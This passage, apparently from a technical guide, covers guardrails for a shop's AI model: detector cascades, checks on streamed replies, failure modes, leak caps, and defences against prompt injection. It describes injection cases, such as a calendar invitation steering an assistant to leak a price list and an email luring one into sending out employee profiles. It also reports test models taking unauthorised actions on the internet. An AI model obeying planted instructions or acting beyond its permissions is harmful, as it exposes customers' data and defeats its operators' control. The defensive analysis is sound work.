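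The saving depends on how many cases the fast check passes on. Minko and colleagues paired GLiNER Guard with YuFeng-XGuard on the multilingual test. Sending 43% of the prompts to the larger model gave an F1 of 77.4%, and sending 62% gave 81.1%, compared with 85.8% when YuFeng-XGuard judged every prompt. At the times measured for single requests, the cascade that sends on 62% would average

20 + 0.62 × 51 ≈ 52 ms

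The cascade is no faster than YuFeng-XGuard alone, and it is less accurate. It still cuts the larger model's work by 38%, but it saves time only if the second check is much slower than the first.

Ordinary traffic should contain fewer doubtful cases than a test full of harmful prompts. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a cascade in which a second model checks only the replies that the first one flags. In a collection of replies to everyday instructions, the first model flagged only 0.215%, and the second cleared about three quarters of those, which left 0.056% blocked. The second model never receives a harmful reply that the first one missed, so on a test with prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, it improved precision but could not improve recall. Passing on uncertain verdicts, whether safe or harmful, as GLiNER Guard's cascade does, can recover some misses, but not those where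 the first model was confident.

### Replies that appear as the model writes them

Most chat assistants stream their replies, showing each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. Streaming makes a wait of several seconds tolerable, but the customer may read an insult or an address before an output guardrail can block it. Software can delete the text from the screen, but this helps only if the customer hasn't read it yet.

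OpenAI's examples for its guardrail library label the two simplest options "Streaming (fast)" and "Blocking (slow)". Streaming shows the text while the checks run, and blocking checks the whole reply before showing any of it. Only blocking guarantees that nobody reads unchecked text, but with streaming the application can still limit the damage by stopping a harmful reply partway through.

Checking the reply in segments is a compromise. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that holds back one sentence at a time. While the model writes the next sentence, the detector checks everything written so far, and the application shows the held sentence only if it passes. The paper's simulation used 160-token replies split into 16 segments, and each check took 36 ms. The table applies these figures to a model that writes 40 tokens a second, ignoring the delay before its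 first token.

| Method | First text appears after | Reply complete after |
|---|---:|---:|
| No check | 0.03 s | 4.00 s |
| One check at the end | 4.04 s | 4.04 s |
| Model pauses for each segment's check | 0.29 s | 4.58 s |
| Model keeps writing during each check | 0.29 s | 4.04 s |

If the model keeps writing while each segment is checked, the checks add only the 36 ms of the last one, because each earlier check finishes before the next segment is ready. The checks fall behind when the model is very fast. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a ten-token segment in about 31 ms, but each check takes 36 ms, so the total delay grows to 102.5 ms.

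Checking a reply in segments also gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. Averaged over five tests, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences, but it also flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point. The false alarm rate would probably be lower on a shop's traffic, because safety tests contain many risky questions, but 7.41% is far above the 0.1% or less that is acceptable for a busy assistant. When SentGuard catches a reply only in its second sentence, the customer has already read the first.

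Detectors trained on complete replies can do much worse on unfinished ones. On Yu and colleagues' streaming test, Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of the safe replies at some point. *From Judgment to Interference* also describes this mismatch between training and use. A developer who moves an existing detector from complete replies to segments therefore has to measure its false alarms again.

### Scoring each token

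A guardrail can also score every token. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate model that scores each token of the reply but judges the prompt as a whole. It flags a reply only after two unsafe tokens in a row, so that one odd token doesn't stop a harmless answer. If the application shows tokens immediately, the first unsafe token is already on the screen when the model flags the reply. On average, the streaming version is about two points less accurate than the version that judges the complete reply.

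A separate model has to keep pace with the one it checks. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measured 9.8 ms per token for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 99.2 ms for the 70-billion-parameter version. A detector that needs 36 ms per token would keep up with the larger model, but with the smaller one, a 160-token reply would take 5.8 seconds instead of 1.6.

PGuard avoids most of this slowdown by using numbers the main model already computes, as the injection probes do. On a model with 122 billion parameters, it slowed text generation by 0.82% to 2.26%. It attaches risk scores to the tokens, which the application can use to report, interrupt or steer the reply. To save computation, it can score only every tenth token, but an application that doesn't hold text back until the next score may then show up to nine unsafe tokens.

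When PGuard detected an unsafe reply, it did so within the first tenth of the text 86.3% of the time. This figure excludes the unsafe replies it missed, so it measures how early PGuard reacts, not how much it catches. The best of its smaller versions averaged an F1 of 86.0% on text responses, slightly below YuFeng-XGuard's 88.1%. But like a probe, PGuard doesn't work for companies that use a hosted model through an API.

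### When a segment cuts an identifier in two

Early warning is useful for toxic replies, because harmful advice or abuse usually runs over several sentences and stopping it early prevents most of it. Personal data is different, because the harm may lie in a single number. Suppose the assistant writes a card number and the stream divides it like this:

- first segment: "The card on file is 4111 1111"
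- second segment: "1111 1111, which expires in May."

Each segment contains eight digits, so a sixteen-digit pattern matches neither. Checking the joined text finds the number, but by then the customer has seen half of it. The guardrail has to hold back any text that could be the start of an identifier. For card numbers, it can hold a run of digits until the next letter arrives and then check the complete run.

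Names and addresses need a longer buffer because they have no fixed form. A program that ends a segment at every full stop would split "M. Chen" in two. The words that identify a phone number may also come after the guardrail has already released the number. For personal data, the buffer should cover at least the whole sentence, and it may be simpler to hold all of a short reply.

Pydantic's guardrail for streams holds each part of the output until it is complete. An ordinary answer may be a single part, so the customer may have to wait for all of it. The guardrail covers only some of the ways an application can receive streamed text, and a developer who uses one of the others can expose the start of a reply before the check finishes. When a tool result arrives as several adjacent pieces of text, Pydantic's ready-made detectors join them before scanning, so they catch a password split between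 two pieces.

### When the check itself fails

When a detector crashes, loses its network connection or takes too long, the application either lets the text through (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed). OpenAI's guardrail library fails open by default, so a misspelt model name in the settings can switch off a check while the application appears to work normally. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe" mode, although it keeps the service running rather than protecting the customer. A stricter setting raises an error instead. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI tells developers to fail closed when a review times out or is unavailable.

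A programming mistake can have the same effect as an outage. A check in Pydantic's add-on should return true to allow a text and false to block it. If it returns the word "unsafe" instead, the software currently treats the word as true, warns the developer and lets the text through. Planted attacks would reveal this mistake on the first day.

During an outage, the detector gives no verdict, so the shop can apply the expected-cost rule using only how common attacks are in its traffic. If one message in 10,000 is an attack that costs €10,000, letting a message through costs €1 on average, while wrongly blocking one costs €5, so the rule favors failing open. But an attacker may be able to cause the failure, for example by sending a text so long that the detector times out. If one in 100 of the messages that time out is an attack, letting each one through costs €100 on average, and the rule favors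 blocking them. The shop can also treat requests differently during an outage, letting the assistant answer questions about the returns policy while refusing all refunds.

In the load test of GLiNER Guard, one request in 20 took 750 ms or longer. With a 750 ms time limit, a guardrail that failed open would have left about 5% of the traffic unchecked, and one that failed closed would have blocked about 5%, almost all of it harmless. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% is of little use if timeouts block 500 times as many messages. Developers should therefore include timeouts in the false-alarm rate and test the check at peak traffic.

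### Retries, messages and logs

When an output guardrail rejects a reply, the application may ask the model to try again. Each attempt costs the customer several more seconds, and it also gives a bad reply another chance to get past the detector. Suppose the model produces an abusive reply every time and the detector catches 90% of them independently. One attempt gets through 10% of the time, but with two retries the chance that one of the three gets through is

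1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Pydantic's software counts each retry toward a fixed limit. After one or two failures, the shop should send a prewritten message or pass the conversation to a person.

The developer also has to decide what to tell the customer about the block. In Pydantic's add-on, a blocked input returns a refusal message, while a blocked output raises an error, and the customer may get a blank screen if the application doesn't handle it. When a check in OpenAI's guardrail library stops a tool call, the agent can by default continue and explain the problem to the user. A useful message tells the customer what to do next, such as rephrasing the question or phoning the shop. It shouldn't name the phrase that triggered the check, because an attacker could then reword the attack to get past it.

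If a check blocks a reply that is already partly on the screen, the refusal message has to replace the visible text. Pydantic's software can signal that it has rejected the response and then send the refusal, so the chat window can clear the unfinished text. Input checks that run in parallel with the model can also leave a partial reply on the screen, since the model may start streaming its answer before the check blocks the question.

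A guardrail that removes a card number from a reply achieves little if the number stays in a log that every developer can open. Pydantic's software never records the removed value in its traces, the step-by-step records developers use to find faults. It records the replacement text and the refusal message only if the developer has turned on content logging, because both can quote the original value.

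Personal data can also remain in the stored conversation, where it is easier to overlook. Pydantic warns that if a redactor cleans a prompt and a later check blocks it, the original prompt stays in the message history. Putting the redactor last prevents this, but the other checks then receive the unredacted text, which is a problem if one of them runs on another company's servers. Redacting a streamed reply changes only what the customer sees, so the stored copy needs its own check.

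For most purposes, the log needs only the time, the rule that fired, the score, the action and a reference number. But reviewers need the text of some blocked messages to find false alarms. The shop can keep a small sample in separate storage, open only to them, and delete it after a few weeks.

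## Why treat these checks as hard limits when detectors make mistakes?

Suppose the shop is choosing between two versions of its assistant, and reviewers have scored replies from each from 0 to 5. System A averages 4.6, but once in 1,000 replies it shows a customer someone else's record. System B averages 4.4 and leaks no records.

Judged by average score alone, the shop should choose A. The reviewers may have given the leaking replies high marks, because a polite and accurate reply can still go to the wrong person. Scoring every leak as zero would hardly change the result. If those replies had scored 4.6 like the rest, A's average would fall by 4.6 / 1,000, which is under 0.005. A would still have a clearly higher average, even though it leaks 200 records a day at 200,000 replies a day.

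The leaks don't show in the average because every reply counts equally and can lose at most five points, however much harm it does.

### A cap or a penalty

Let q be a system's average quality and v the share of its replies that contain a violation, such as a leak. If the shop treats the violation as a limit, it chooses the system with

the highest q, among those with v ≤ c

where c is a cap that it sets in advance. If it treats the violation as part of the score, it chooses the system with

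the highest q − λ × v

where λ is a penalty in points per violation. A cap of one leak in a million replies rules out A, however good its other replies are. With a penalty, A still beats B as long as 4.6 − λ / 1,000 is above 4.4, which is true for any penalty below 200 points. That is 40 times the length of the whole scale.

But a penalty of 201 points leads to the same choice as the cap, so one could object that a cap is only an unstated penalty. A shop that loses 0.2 points on each of 1,000 replies to prevent one leak gives up 200 points to do so, even if no one writes that number down. The expected-cost rule for blocking a single text also assigns a penalty to a failure, C_miss.

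The objection is mostly right about the mathematics, but there are exceptions when only a few systems are available. Suppose a System C averages 4.45 and leaks four times in 10,000 replies. With a cap of five leaks in 10,000, the shop would choose C. No penalty would lead to that choice, because C beats B only if the penalty is below 125 points and beats A only if it is above 250. This is only a weak argument for caps, because the shop could send 40% of its traffic to A and the rest to B, which would leak as rarely as C and average 4.48.

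A better reason to use a cap is that nobody knows the right penalty. Suppose the shop settles on 500 points after comparing A with B. Next year it tests a system that averages 4.6 and leaks once in 10,000 replies. The penalty takes off only 0.05 points, so the new system beats B even though it leaks 20 records a day. The cap is also a judgement, but it is much easier to discuss than a 500-point penalty, which few people would have an opinion about. A manager, a lawyer and a customer can all understand a limit of one leak in a million replies, which for this shop is one every five days, and say whether they would accept it.

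The people harmed also differ from those who benefit. With A, most customers get slightly better answers, while 200 others each day have their records exposed, and some of those may never have used the assistant. Under a penalty, enough small gains to the first group can outweigh any loss to the second. A cap limits the loss but doesn't determine who suffers it, so the shop may need a separate cap for each group of customers.

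Regulators don't offset a breach against good service either. Under the GDPR, the shop has the same duty to report a risky leak however good its other 199,999 replies were that day. But the law doesn't always require perfection. For example, the EU's new bans on AI-generated sexual images allow for a rare failure if the supplier's safeguards were adequate.

The shop can use the expected-cost rule to decide about single texts and still refuse to launch any system whose leak rate exceeds the cap.

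A cap of exactly zero would be impossible to verify. If B leaked nothing in 3,000 test replies, its true rate could still be one in 1,000, the same as A's. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) recommends that rules about a text's meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated attacker. It also warns that blocking more is not automatically safer, because a blocked text may be a warning or remedy that somebody needed. Quality has to stay in the formula because an assistant that never replies would satisfy any cap on leaks.

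### Two meanings of "hard"

People who call a guardrail a hard limit may mean that the response to a flag is automatic. For example, when the card-number pattern matches, the software masks the number even if the reply is otherwise helpful. They may also mean that the failure can't happen, for example because the assistant has no access to card numbers. A detector can be a hard limit only in the first sense, because whatever it misses goes through, even if the product's setting is labeled "block". On hamel.dev, Husain warns developers against blindly adopting ready-made guardrails based on language models and advises them to read the prompt each one uses.

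For some rules, nobody can build a perfect detector. Amer and colleagues call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They proved that, for a model that can produce any text, an exact guard exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks it. A rule that bans a fixed list of phrases is decidable because a program can search for them.

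A ban on programs that delete files is undecidable. A program might run a second program and delete a file only if the second one finishes. To classify the first program, the guard has to work out whether the second ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. A guard that catches every forbidden program must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones.

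This theorem doesn't explain the errors of detectors such as PIGuard and Privacy Filter, which had more ordinary causes. Real models produce texts of limited length, and for any fixed length an exact guard exists in principle, because the forbidden texts form a finite list. The theorem also doesn't set a minimum error rate, since the texts a guard gets wrong may be ones that nobody ever writes.

A more encouraging result from Amer and colleagues is that a monitor can enforce a ban on named actions exactly if it sees everything a program does while running and can halt the program before any step. For example, the monitor can stop the program when it tries to delete a file, so it doesn't have to predict the deletion from the program's text.

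### Personal data, abuse and injection

For personal data, the shop can guarantee a rule about form, such as never sending sixteen digits in a row. But it wants to keep customers' data from reaching the wrong person, and that depends on who reads the text as well as what it contains. The shop can guarantee this only at the database, by blocking access to the record. Most leaks are accidents, so the leak rate should stay fairly stable from week to week unless the software or the traffic changes. The shop can estimate that rate from samples and compare it with the cap.

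The shop can't get such a guarantee for abusive language. The harm is in the words themselves, and because reviewers disagree about the difficult cases, nobody can write a complete rule for the software to enforce. The shop could rule out abuse by sending only replies that its staff had written in advance, but then it would have little use for a language model. Otherwise, it can block the clear cases automatically and set a maximum rate for the abusive replies that reviewers find in samples. This is a limit only in the weaker sense, but it does prevent a high average score for friendliness from offsetting an abusive reply.

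Prompt injection is the hardest of the three to detect, but software can often prevent the damage with certainty, because the damage is usually an action that can be blocked. If the sales manager's mail program blocks all email to addresses outside the company, her assistant can't email the price list to an outsider, whatever the calendar invitation contains. Removing permissions doesn't help when an injection changes only what the assistant writes, such as a summary that leaves out bad news, because the assistant needs no permission to write it.

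### Why an attacker is different from bad luck

A detector with 90% recall misses about ten attacks in 100 if the attacks resemble those in the test. But an attacker who finds one wording that gets through can send it 100 times. Attackers who adapt to a detector lower its recall, so future losses can exceed what a rate measured on old attacks would suggest.

Amer and colleagues express this as a minimum expected loss. If an attacker is behind a share α of all uses, gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and causes a loss of at least λ each time (here an amount of money, not a penalty in points), the expected loss per use is at least

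α × σ × λ

Suppose one message in 10,000 comes from an attacker, half of those attacks succeed, and each success costs €10,000. The expected loss is at least 0.0001 × 0.5 × €10,000 = €0.50 per message, or €500,000 a day at a million messages a day. This loss is possible even with a detector that classifies 99.995% of messages correctly and misses only the successful attacks.

A developer can reduce σ with a better detector, but the attacker partly controls it. A fixed rule can limit λ, the loss from one success, however clever the attacker is. For example, if the shop's payment software refuses any refund above €50, λ is about €50 for that kind of attack. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) makes the same distinction. The safety argument for a guardrail is that the model is unlikely to obey the attacker, while the argument for fixed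 rules on the agent's actions is that only certain actions are possible even if the model obeys.

### The case for detection, and the case against relying on it

Detectors do stop attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues ran two small open models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, as agents on 13 tasks. Without defences, the models tried to carry out the attacker's instruction in 67% and 86% of attacks. Marking the untrusted text and adding a detector cut these rates to 12% and 0%. The smaller model then completed 37% of harmless tasks instead of 50%, although with 78 runs each the difference could be due to chance.

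The same researchers had assumed in a simulation that a persistent attacker would eventually defeat every combination of guardrails. With the larger model, however, they estimated that the detector would still stop every attack over ten attempts. But the attacks were fixed and not designed to get past that detector, so the result supports using a detector but gives less reason to trust one.

Detection also slows attackers down and exposes them, according to OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a separate guide from its Top 10 list. Automatic blocking can prevent all harm from an attack if the system detects it with enough confidence, but the benefit depends on the detector's accuracy and on how well attackers evade it. The guide also recommends limiting how often each user can call the model. At one attempt per minute, an attack that needs 10,000 attempts takes about a week, and somebody may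 notice the failures before it succeeds.

The opposing view is that an application's security should never depend on a detector. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), puts it most firmly in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the article behind the NCSC's December 2025 warning about prompt injection. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no internal boundary between instructions and data. He advises developers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the model can call.

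OpenAI, which sells agents and so has little reason to exaggerate the problem, broadly agrees. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported the company's view that such attacks may never be fully "solved". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why filters on incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, which increasingly resemble the tricks that fraudsters use on people. In one 2025 example, an email about restructuring claimed that the assistant was fully authorised to retrieve employee profiles and submit them to a "compliance" system. The attack worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. To catch such an email, a filter has to recognise a lie, often without the information needed to check it.

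*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven existing injection detectors on legal contracts and found none of them usable.

These two positions are compatible, because a developer can use a detector without depending on it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies including the NCSC co-wrote, recommends injection filters but describes input controls as able to "partially mitigate" common risks. It also recommends several overlapping controls, so that one failure doesn't compromise the whole system.

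OWASP's 2026 Top 10 gives similar advice for when a filter fails. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP considers it most effective to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to design the rest of the system accordingly. Developers should limit what the model may do and where its outputs may go, and give it fewer tools, with fewer functions and permissions.

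The NCSC repeated the point after several incidents in which AI models took actions that nobody had approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the agency's interim advice from 20 August, which it plans to replace with formal guidance. The NCSC advises organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or an agent framework. For riskier uses, it advises them to isolate the agent, give it only the access the task requires, and make sure they can stop it immediately.

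### Keeping data and permissions from the model

The simplest firm limit is to withhold data that the model doesn't need. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, distinguishes this kind of enforcement from annotation, where the developer leaves the secret in the prompt and adds a warning not to reveal it. With annotation, the result still depends on the model. If software removes the secret before the model sees the prompt, the model can't repeat it unless it happens to generate the same text.

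The shop can do this by taking the customer number from the login rather than from the model. If the assistant swaps two digits and requests order 4471, the database returns nothing because that order belongs to someone else. The limit also prevents the assistant from helping a woman who writes on behalf of her elderly father, even if he has given his permission.

Access rights apply the same idea to an agent's actions. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to check its permissions at every call. In one invented scenario from their guidance, a support agent checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent. Because the agent keeps relying on the old approval, the attacker eventually reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

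A stricter rule, which David C takes from a discussion on X, is to reduce the model's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. After reading an outsider's invitation, the manager's assistant could do only what that outsider could do. It couldn't leak the price list because it couldn't open it. But it also couldn't use the list to answer a customer's email, which is the kind of job the manager bought it for. The Record noted that the person who proposed the idea had acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

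### Lists of permitted actions and destinations

A fixed list can restrict which tools an agent may use, which addresses it may write to and which websites it may contact. The NCSC recommends blocking all network connections by default, where possible, and allowing only the necessary ones. Listing allowed destinations is safer than listing forbidden ones, because an attacker can register a new address.

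How well such a limit works depends on its details. Aljumaily and colleagues built four versions and tested them against 33 ways of carrying out an attack, including extra recipients in an email and web addresses that resemble permitted ones. They then used each version with the two open models.

| Limit on the agent's actions | Attack variants let through, of 33 | Attacks that succeeded, smaller model | Attacks that succeeded, larger model |
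|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 66% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Stricter checks on arguments | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions limited to the task | 1 | 1% | 8% |

Limiting which tools an agent can use does little by itself, because an agent allowed to send email can send it to anyone. In the tests with real models, simple and strict checks on tool arguments performed alike only because the attacks didn't vary the arguments to get around the checks. In the simulation, where the attacker did vary them, the simple checks failed in 85% of campaigns and the strict ones in 31%.

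With permissions limited to the task, the models still tried to carry out the attacker's instruction in 64% and 84% of attacks, but almost none of the attacks succeeded. Those that did all came from one task, in which the agent was supposed to write a status report and the attacker made it write a false one. The agent had permission to write the report, and no check on tools or addresses could determine whether the report was true.

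In the test, the larger model completed 99% of harmless tasks with or without these limits. The smaller one improved from 50% to 71%, because the limits also stopped unauthorised actions that it took by mistake. But the researchers knew in advance which actions each of the 13 tasks needed. A shop writing permissions for every request a customer might make would forget some, which would block legitimate tasks, and any permissions that were too broad would leave room for unauthorised actions.

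Fixed rules can also fail because someone sets them up wrongly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents, describes an incident report of Anthropic's unreleased models taking unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests. The company had deliberately left off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and some test environments had internet access, in some cases because of a configuration mistake. The NCSC warns that agents may find such weaknesses themselves. The guarantee from Amer and colleagues applies only if the monitor observes every action and can stop it, so one forgotten connection would invalidate the guarantee.

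### Asking a person

Human approval suits decisions that no fixed rule can make, such as whether an unusual refund is fair. ChatGPT's Safe Url safeguard tries to detect when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. When it does, according to OpenAI's article, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. The approval step protects the user only when Safe Url detects the transmission. Requiring approval for every outgoing message wouldn't depend on detection, but it would interrupt the user far more often.

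People also make mistakes, especially when they review many requests. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who initially catches 90% of harmful requests and becomes less careful as requests add up. The reviewer was the only defence against a model that kept making requests under an attacker's full control. The attacker got at least one severe action approved in every run, and in 93% of runs even when the reviewer never tired. When the software automatically refused everything after the first request, the figure fell to 17%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell from 99.5% to 95.4%.

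The figures depend on assumptions about the reviewer, and no real people took part. But anyone with a small chance of approving each bad request will probably approve one eventually if the requests never stop. The shop should therefore limit the number of requests and set a fixed maximum on refunds that applies even if a person approves a larger one by mistake. OpenAI makes a similar comparison with human support staff, whose employers limit the refunds they can give because customers will sometimes deceive them.

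### Planning before reading

An agent normally chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, so text planted in a result can influence the plan. A developer can prevent this by having the system plan from the user's request alone, before it reads anything from outside.

If the sales manager writes "send Lina my appointments for Thursday", the plan is to read the calendar, extract Thursday's entries and email them to Lina. The planted invitation then enters only as data. It may add a strange sentence to the email, but it can't add a recipient or a step that opens the price list. CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, works this way and also checks at each tool call whether the data may go to that destination. According to Aljumaily and colleagues, it solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with provable security, while an undefended system solved 84%.

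So the defended system failed at about one in twelve of the tasks that the undefended system could do. The loss will be larger when the next step depends on what the agent reads. If the manager writes "deal with this email for me", no one can plan the steps without reading the email. The developer could let the agent read it and then propose a plan for the manager to approve, but she would have to notice if the email had altered the plan.

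For some tasks, the remaining risk may be too high whatever limits the developer sets. David C suggests that such tasks may not be a good use for a language model, and the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Companies already sell agents that go well beyond this. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that reads web pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, and acknowledges that the agent is a more valuable target because it can do more of the user's work.
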